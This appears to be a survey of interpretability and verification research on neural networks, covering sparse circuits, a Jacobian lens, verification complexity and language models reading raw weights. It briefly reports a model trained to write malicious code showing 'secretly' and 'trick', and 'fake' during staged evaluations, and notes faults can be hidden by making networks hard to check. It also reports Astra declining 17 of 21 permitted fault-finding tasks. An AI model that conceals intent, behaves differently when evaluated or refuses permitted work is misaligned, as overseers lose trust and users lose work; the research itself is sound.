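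One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer contains one unit that is active on any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit, which determines the closing mark.

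Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even with all its other parts working, and dense models of similar ability failed too. Auditors want results like this, where understanding a mechanism reveals a vulnerability.

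Each of these accounts took a researcher about a day of work, even though the team chose three circuits that looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit has 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit has 283 connections, and the team doubts that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance, as an auditor looking for unknown faults would have to.

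Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the best commercial models. They have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed which mark the dense model produced, but these are early results on very small models.

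Limiting the number of active units, as Korznikov and colleagues did, seems to harm performance less. From 35 small models, they estimate that making a layer 2.3 times as wide would be enough to offset the increase in loss from cutting its active units from 64 to 8. The gain in legibility is also smaller, since every unit may still connect to every other through the layer's dense weights.

### Reading activations as words

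In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid the labelling step. They look for directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word, and that word serves as the direction's label. They tested the method mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The Jacobian lens is a grid of numbers J, calculated for each layer of a model. It measures how a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying the layer's activations h by J, and then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into token scores, gives a ranked list of tokens. Because J is an average, the list reflects what the activations tend to make the model say in general, and not only in the prompt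 at hand.

In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

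These experiments partly answer Duede, since they identify directions with specific contents and show that changing them changes the output as expected. But he distinguishes the role a representation plays inside a model from its relation to things in the world. The experiments establish that role without showing that the model's rugby direction corresponds to anything accurate about rugby.

The lens can reveal things the output does not. In a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". In other tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional" during staged evaluations. Each direction is already paired with a token, so the lens does not need a separate labeller.

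A single readout is short enough to read, because usually no more than about 25 lens directions are strongly active at once. But there is one readout for each layer and position, and Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 layers. For a text of 1,000 tokens, listing 25 words per readout gives 625,000 words, which would take about 42 hours to read.

The larger limitation is that the lens is incomplete. It covers at most 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations, works only for concepts that are single tokens, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. Information can also affect the model's output without appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next.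 An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model is not using some information.

### Whether larger models are harder to interpret

Among ARC's three tiny networks, which ranged from 10 to 432 parameters, the larger ones were harder to explain. Many researchers expect the same of large models, but few have tested it directly. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, by counting how many attention heads must be switched off to destroy 80 per cent of a model's performance on a task. A low count means the task depends on a few identifiable parts.

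He used three tasks: working out which of two named people received something, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts such as capital cities.

| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

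Size has no consistent effect within the Pythia or Qwen2.5 family, but the two families differ greatly. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the design of the attention blocks. In Pythia every head has its own weights, but in Qwen2.5 groups of heads share some of theirs, as they do in most leading commercial models. He concludes that large models may be easier to study than people assume. (He gives two different counts for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.)

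That conclusion goes further than his measurements. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, as he acknowledges. Disabling a shared part affects every head that uses it, so disabling one part can do more damage in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, both names and facts depend on the first layer, which suggests that he may have disabled something that many tasks need, rather than a part that specifically handles names or facts.

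Other measures do improve with size. Gao and colleagues found that sparse models with more parameters in total, but the same number of nonzero ones, had lower loss and smaller circuits. They could not extend this result beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in module of human-understandable concepts. Four measures of their interpretability improved as computing power increased a thousandfold, and the researchers then built a version with 8 billion parameters. The developers designed both kinds of model to be interpretable, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

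Gurnee and colleagues studied ordinary commercial models of several sizes. When they told a model to concentrate on something while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens tended to show it more often in larger models. This could mean that larger models are more legible, or only that they follow the instruction better.

Venkatesh cites contrary evidence from earlier work on a model with 70 billion parameters, in which the standard techniques still located the relevant parts but researchers only partly understood what those parts did. He also cites a finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. So locating a circuit may stay feasible as models grow while explaining it becomes harder, and a count of attention heads measures only the first.

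These comparisons also mostly use tasks that small models can do. Recalling a capital city may use no more parts in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with half a billion, but the larger model can also do things the smaller one cannot, and each of those needs explaining too. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models. They also say that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

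## Why exact checking becomes infeasible as networks grow

An auditor can prove something about a network's behaviour without labelling its features or understanding its units. In verification, a computer program looks for a mathematical proof that a network has a property for every input in a stated set. The hospital might want to know that no laboratory error within the normal margin could move a certain patient's risk from below 50 per cent to above it. A proof would cover every such error, while testing can cover only some of them.

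Exact proofs about a network's behavior are hard to find because a network can follow different formulas in different parts of its input space, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Regions where a network is linear

A ReLU unit, the common kind that turns negative totals into zero, is either on or off for a given input. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines a network's activation pattern as a list with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For all inputs with the same pattern, each unit either always outputs zero or always outputs a weighted sum, so multiplying the layers together reduces the whole network to one linear formula.

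The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the network is linear within each region. ARC relied on this when it checked its 10-parameter network region by region.

A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ conceivable on/off patterns. Ten units give 1,024. If the hospital's network has 10,000 units, the number of patterns has more than 3,000 digits. Many of these patterns cannot occur, because the units constrain one another. For example, if one unit turns on for patients over 60 and another for patients over 75, no patient can turn on the second without the first.

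### Twenty layers of the tent function

A small example shows how depth multiplies the regions. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units can compute it:

T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

For x = 0.3, the unit on the right is off and the result is 0.6. For x = 0.75, the units output 0.75 and 0.25, so the result is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

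Suppose the output goes into another copy of the same two units. As x moves from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the new copy's output traces the full tent shape twice, giving a graph with four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2ᵏ.

| Layers | Units | Linear pieces | Maximum with the same units in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
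| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 41 |

The 20-layer network and a one-layer network with 40 units both have 121 parameters. Someone who checked one piece a second would finish the one-layer network in 41 seconds and the 20-layer network in 12 days. A 40-layer network would take about 35,000 years.

But a person who knew how the network was built could work out the range of its outputs without checking every piece. The tent function turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range, so twenty copies in a row do too. The number of pieces measures how much work it takes to go through every case, and a good argument can sometimes avoid most of that work.

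### How many patterns trained networks use

The tent network needs carefully chosen weights. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that when weights are random, as they are before training, the average number of patterns is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For 40 units and one input, that is about 40 rather than a million. In the paper's experiments, the number stayed close to this bound during training, even when the networks had to memorise data, which should increase it.

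So the tent network is a poor guide to what depth does in practice. But the bound still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 10,000 units and only 20 inputs, it is 10^80, which is far smaller than 2^10,000 but still too many regions to check one by one.

### How a verifier works

A verification program, or verifier, is designed to avoid listing the regions. For example, it might check the claim that the tent function always gives outputs between 0 and 1 for inputs between 0 and 1.

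1. An engineer states the property as a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. Here the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1, and any output below 0 or above 1 is unsafe.
2. The verifier encodes the network as a list of constraints, each of which links one unit's output to that unit's inputs.
3. It bounds the outputs by carrying ranges through the layers. The two units output between 0 and 1 and between 0 and ½, so their combination must lie between −2 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for combinations of values that can't occur together.
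4. It splits the problem into cases. If x is below ½, the right-hand unit is off and the output is 2x. If x is above ½, both units are on and the output is 2 − 2x. Both formulas stay between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.

Loose bounds get looser with depth. If the verifier carried simple ranges through 20 tent layers without splitting the layers into cases, it could prove only that the output lies between −2,097,150 and 1,048,576. If it split every layer and kept every combination of cases, it would have to check more than a million combinations. If it instead proved that each layer's output lies between 0 and 1 and used that range as the input to the next layer, it would have to check only 40 cases.

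Some verifiers stop at the bounding step. They are sound, meaning they never prove anything false, but incomplete, because they sometimes return "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but it may run out of time.

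According to the same paper, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such properties is NP-hard. A method that worked quickly on every network could therefore also be used to quickly solve a large family of difficult problems, including logic puzzles with many yes/no variables. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

ReLU units make verification this hard because they can compute logical operations. If inputs are 0 or 1, a unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes "not", and a unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "and". In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that a program can quickly turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether a network ever outputs 1 could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

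### What verifiers can prove now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines case splitting with bounds that track linear formulas and are tighter than simple ranges. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample.

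| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet16 is about as large as GPT-2 Small, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Each property covers only one image and holds if small changes to that image do not change the network's answer. Some properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

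The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet 77 of their problems remained unsettled. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinearity than simple ReLU networks do, which makes them harder to bound. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tools had 100 seconds for each transformer problem and an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 problem, and the researchers who proposed the transformer problems had left out images that a simpler method could verify easily. Still, a network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed.

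One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. The competition could not confirm these proofs. The proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one such answer.

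When a verifier proves a property, the result also depends on the program that produced it, as Tymoczko said of the proof of the four-colour theorem. Ladner and colleagues mention a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs, which could remove the need to trust the verifier itself.

### Three questions about one decision

Verification requires the auditor to specify in advance what to check. A patient or doctor is more likely to want an explanation of a particular decision, and computing one exactly can be at least as hard as verification.

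Barceló and colleagues study models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Suppose the hospital has a simplified model of this kind that flags patients for a longer stay. Someone might ask three questions about it.

- What is the smallest number of entries in this patient's record that would have to change for the model to stop flagging her?
- What is the smallest set of entries that guarantees the flag, whatever the other entries are?
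- If certain entries are fixed, how many of the possible records that contain them does the model flag?

The table shows how hard it is for a computer to answer each question exactly.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
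| Number of flagged records | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as feasible. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers are easy to check. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which researchers believe is harder still. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even with instant answers to every NP-complete problem.

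Linear models are easy to handle in the top row because their inputs do not interact. A program can rank the entries by how much changing each one would lower the patient's score, and start with the one that would lower it most.

Every question in the table is at least as hard to answer for networks as for the other models, but the table doesn't always match ordinary judgements about transparency. Counting flagged records is as hard for a linear model as for a network, although hardly anyone would call a small linear model opaque. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A computer might also answer one of these questions easily but give an answer too long for a doctor to use.

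The paper also compares shallow networks with deep ones. The problems in the table are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the standard categories cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer classification and limiting the number of digits in each weight, the paper shows that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on an unproven assumption of a type common in complexity theory.

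A combination of models can be hard to explain even when each model is simple. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study models that reach a decision by vote. They prove that computing explanations is intractable with just two linear models but manageable with a small number of decision trees. Making each model tiny does not remove the problem when there are many of them.

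### Proving that a circuit is right

Researchers who trace a circuit by switching off parts of a network usually test it on a limited set of inputs, so the circuit may not match the network on inputs they didn't try. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification to rule out such mismatches within a chosen region of inputs.

One method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feeds both the same input. In the copy, constants replace the activations of everything outside the circuit. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. This can be as hard as ordinary verification. For example, an empty circuit has a constant output, so proving that it matches the network means proving that the network's own output always stays within the set amount of that constant, which is an ordinary verification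 problem.

Finding the smallest matching circuit is harder, because a network with 1,000 parts has 2^1,000 possible circuits. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example network has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. Part A outputs x₂, parts B and C both output x₁, parts D and E both output 1 when the inputs differ, and part F always outputs 0. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the network outputs x₂.

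| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | A |

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced quasi-minimal circuits in their 2025 work on the complexity of circuit discovery. A program can find one by repeatedly halving the search, which takes about ten checks for a network with 1,000 parts. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding a locally minimal circuit may need about a million checks for this network, because the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of parts. Quasi-minimality is a much weaker guarantee, since the quasi-minimal circuit in the example keeps five parts when one would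 be enough.

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on standard image networks using the verifier α,β-CROWN. They report that very small changes to the input could break circuits that researchers had found by sampling. Their guarantees hold throughout regions that someone has to choose, and each check in the search is a separate verification problem.

### What worst-case results leave open

NP-hardness describes how the hardest cases scale, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to check. The aircraft networks have 300 units each, which gives about 10^90 conceivable activation patterns. The first attempts to verify their properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

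The competition included 100 networks built from random logic puzzles, the kind of problem used in the hardness proofs. The puzzles had up to 100 yes/no variables, which allows about 10^30 combinations, and four tools solved all of them.

Realistic cases can also be hard to check. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) discusses a decision tree that distinguishes images of "0" from images of "1". A program can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" whatever the other pixels show. But this guarantee also covers images that nobody will give the tree, such as pictures of cats. To exclude them, the program needs a second model that recognises realistic images. If that model is a neural network, finding the explanation becomes NP-hard, even though the tree is unchanged. Somebody who wants to hide a fault can also deliberately make a network hard to check, in some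 cases by using cryptography.

Approximate answers are often enough. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently estimate the number of records a linear model flags to within any chosen percentage of the true number. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this efficiently for every network. But the hospital might only need to know what share of records the model flags, to within one percentage point. About 10,000 random records would be enough, regardless of the size of the network. The two results are compatible because an error of one percentage point can be many times larger than the true share when that share is tiny. Sampling works well for common faults, but 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one record in a billion, which a proof would cover.

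Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The table shows four of the classifiers, which sort small colour pictures into ten classes. An image counts as certified if the verifier proved that the classifier's answer is correct and stays correct under any permitted change. The permitted change is the largest shift allowed in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

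| Permitted change | Network | Correct | Certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller change, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. For the larger change, widening barely affected checking, but both networks misclassified more than four in ten images. A hospital would have to decide whether a guarantee for some patients was worth more mistakes overall. Training for verifiability can make exact checking practical, but these results give little reason to expect it to do so without reducing accuracy.

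### Stating the property for a language model

A verifier needs an exact description of the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs. For an image classifier, an engineer can write "every pixel within 2/255 of its original value" and "any class other than cat". An auditor of a chatbot may want to prove that it never gives dangerous medical advice, but nobody has an exact definition of dangerous advice. She could train a classifier to recognise it and verify that the classifier never flags the chatbot's answers, but the proof would not rule out dangerous advice that the classifier fails to recognise.

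The number of possible inputs is also a problem, since nobody can try every sequence of tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access may have to try them all in the worst case, because the one bad input could be among those it has not tried. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure a program can reason about, such as the sentences that fit a certain grammar. But users do not keep to a grammar, so a proof about such a set would leave out most of what people could type.

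safeNLP, a set of competition problems, shows how researchers have tried to get around the difficulty of exactly checking large networks. The text it covers consists of medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human.

1. The researchers take a sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Another model turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers.
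3. The researchers draw the smallest box that contains all these lists, with a lower and an upper limit for each number.
4. A verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The winner settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, a box can contain points that do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type. A paraphrase the researchers did not think of may also fall outside the box. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers.

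Researchers have also begun to prove properties of parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on the attention in the first layer of GPT-2 Small for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs, at about one second per sample. The researchers extended the method to the second layer of GPT-2 Small and of a larger version of GPT-2. These results cover only attention near a few chosen inputs and don't certify what the model will write.

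## Reading a network from its raw weights

An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model may not know which properties to try to prove. She could instead give its weights to a language model and ask what the network does. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra could answer that question for small networks. Other researchers tested the claim within days.

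### The claim and an early objection

Takehi and colleagues printed the weights as plain text, one line for each input to a layer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists their results and repeats the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without a list of candidates, Astra named the video game that each of four small networks played. It also named the shape that each of three image generators drew. In another experiment, Astra raised a small language model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights.

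The software developer Matthew Honnibal objected that the post described very different set-ups as "natively" reading weights. Only three of the experiments used the raw numbers alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could run Python code, and in the maths experiment it could also run the model it was editing. This matters because engineers with white-box access have always been able to compute with weights, whereas understanding a network just by reading its numbers would be new.

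Access made a large difference in one of the post's own experiments. Given the weights of two versions of a small language model, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell which version flattered its users. Once it could see attention patterns on prompts it had written, it chose correctly for all three pairs. Kundu's Opus 5.5 chose correctly in all six attempts without running the models, but he had trained his own versions, so the two results are hard to compare.

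### Naming the game

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the reading experiments at the Alan Turing Institute in three days. They showed Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of each of the four game networks three times, and each model named the right game in all 12 attempts. The team then shuffled the weights within each layer's grid, which keeps the same numbers but destroys what the network computes. Both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their correct answers had depended on the weights and not just on hints in the question.

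Most of the useful information was in the first layer. Each network receives the game as a 10-by-10 grid, with a separate copy for each kind of object, and the researchers tell the language model which copy shows the player, the moving objects, the rewards or the obstacles. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so if no ball ever enters a cell, that input is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values. The larger weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appeared during training. The blogger Sean Goedecke drew such maps with a few lines of code, and a person can easily see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze in them.

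To test whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games, two of which they had designed. They asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra got right | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | The name, and the nine holes in a square | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
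| A falling asteroid that must hit a spaceship and dodge its bullets | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | That "up" and "down" fire, in one run of three | That a shot that misses comes back round the screen |

Astra recovered the layout of the games but mostly missed how they worked. It called the asteroid game "Frogger" all three times, although its description of the game was nearly right. It answered correctly about the shooter by noticing that the player never leaves the middle row, yet "up" and "down" have strong weights, and inferring that those actions must do something other than move the player. It gave this answer with 64 per cent confidence.

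Reading the layout of the hospital's network would be like learning that it uses the time of a blood test but not whether a night-time test raises or lowers a patient's risk, and an auditor would need to know both.

### A network that can be turned back into code

Language models did much better at reading networks that a language model had written. Astra can write the weights of a Breakout network in a single reply, without training or running anything. Its network has 20,486 weights, of which 815 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Opus 5.5 and Astra in separate sessions and asked each to translate it into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but had instructions not to run the network.

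Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the team tested. Opus 5.5 needed about six minutes. The network ignores the bricks. One pair of units registers the ball's direction, another four calculate its landing column, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot.

Those 815 weights are nearly twice the 432 in the largest of ARC's tiny networks, and ARC could not explain most of that network's units. In Astra's network, a few units do one job each, and weights as large as 1,000 make them behave like on/off switches. A network trained to play the game uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08. The comparison supports the view that dense interaction matters more than the number of parameters, although ARC also set a higher standard for understanding.

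Even a network that works poorly can be translated. The team also obtained a matching program for a network that scored about one point at Breakout, written by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. However, language models had written all four networks that the team translated, so the result does not show that a trained network could be translated too.

People mostly train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to write a short program for. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. A trained network with the same architecture reached 96.7 per cent.

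### How size affects reading without tools

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested reading and computing separately. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. In most of the simulations, they planted a relationship between the risk of death and some invented laboratory values, so they knew what there was to find. One kind was a threshold above which the risk rose, and the other was an interaction in which the risk rose only when two values were both high.

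Astra had to write a simpler formula that reproduced the network's predictions. The relationship counted as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half its actual strength. The calculator in the table let Astra run Python code on either the weights and the network's predictions or the predictions alone.

| Weights | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
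|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra's answers at 3,457 weights were unreliable, even though four out of six succeeded. Its formulas put the strength of the interaction anywhere from zero to 2.4 times the true value. In the failed replies, Astra reported that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned. Instead, it had worked out how the prediction changed around one typical patient and extended those slopes in straight lines.

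That shortcut cannot capture an interaction, because a straight-line formula adds a fixed amount for each value regardless of the other. In the simulation, two high values together multiplied the odds of death by about five, while one high value alone changed them very little.

With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when it could see only the network's predictions, so it learned at least as much from running the network as from its weights. These networks have only 20 inputs, which make 190 pairs, and a program can vary each pair and measure how the prediction changes. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

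### Finding a biased group of patients

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 per cent of the patients. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs, but it also wrongly reported a problem in one of six runs on an unbiased network.

When Astra had no tools, the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Told in one sentence to answer the request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a fault, usually because the task had no exact answer. With a longer instruction to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none. It then found the biased group in two of three runs, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

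An ordinary search program with no language model found the group in less than a second, also with the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that search knowing what kind of group they had planted. Astra's advantage was that it designed its own search without being told what kind of fault to look for, but the fault was a simple one in a network of 209 weights.

### Changing the weights without changing the network

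The shuffling test shows that a language model's answer depends on the weights, but the model might just be recognising a familiar arrangement of numbers rather than using what the weights compute. Liu and Yang checked this by rewriting two networks of 105 weights so that most of the numbers changed or moved while the networks' predictions stayed the same.

1. They put the eight hidden units in a different order, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.
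2. For half of the units, they reversed the sign of every incoming weight, the bias and the outgoing weight.

Reversing the signs makes no difference because the networks use the activation function tanh, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A unit with a total of 0.7 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3 × tanh(0.7), or about 1.81. After the reversal it contributes −3 × tanh(−0.7), which is also about 1.81. A network with eight units has 8! × 2⁸, or about 10 million, equivalent versions.

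Astra found the same two relationships in the rewritten networks, at almost the same strengths (2.44 compared with 2.35 before, and 1.71 compared with 1.72). This suggests that Astra had worked out what the networks computed and had not just recognised a pattern in the file.

One weakness of this control is that someone who measured only the size of the weights leaving each input would get the same result before and after the rewriting. Kundu, who used a similar control, found it close to trivial for Opus 5.5. It is more convincing in Liu and Yang's experiment because Astra had to give the relationships' strengths, and its formulas accounted for 96 or 97 per cent of the variation in the predictions, which it could not have achieved from the sizes of the weights alone. But the control covers only two very small networks.

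### Guesses based on familiar data

A language model can also get the right answer by recognising a famous data set. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Some of the networks sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes of vehicles and animals. Without tools, Opus 5.5 named the collection with 90 and 92 per cent confidence.

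Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, so that the vehicles were no longer in their usual positions. Opus 5.5 correctly found the group of vehicle outputs in its new position from the last layer, but it supplied the class names from memory, in CIFAR-10's standard order. It described the outputs for automobiles, ships and trucks as four-legged animals, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

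Another network classified satellite photographs of land with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5 described it, with 70 per cent confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature for dark green made one output more likely, but it labelled that output "frog" when the output stood for trees.

Opus 5.5 was better at questions it could answer with local arithmetic. Ahmed stopped training one network after three updates, and Opus 5.5 worked out that there had been about three. One clue was a set of running averages that start at 1 and keep nine-tenths of their old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, and the stored numbers were close to that.

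Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, but Kundu found a similar pattern with repeated attempts. He added unused inputs and outputs to networks for four control tasks so that their shape would not reveal the task. This accidentally gave them the shape of a network for LunarLander, a well-known task, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. He also asked it which language each of three text models had learned from, and it answered "English" all 15 times, though only one of the models had learned from English. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it did not assign a purpose to every file of numbers.

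### A benchmark for reading weights

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks, ten of which test how well language models can read a network's weights. These ten include naming what a small network learned to do, and comparing a model's weights before and after further training to work out what it learned. The language models may analyse the weights with code but must not run the network.

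That rule is difficult to enforce. A limit on computing power would block legitimate work, because some permitted analyses need more arithmetic than running the network does. Instead, the benchmark's software tracks how the language model's code uses the weights and flags calculations that look like one layer feeding into the next.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the reading scores ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.93 for GPT-6.1-sol, with Opus 5.5 at 0.74. These are lower bounds because any run the software flagged scored zero until somebody reviewed it, and nobody had yet. Each model tried each task only once or twice, with one random seed, so small differences between models mean little.

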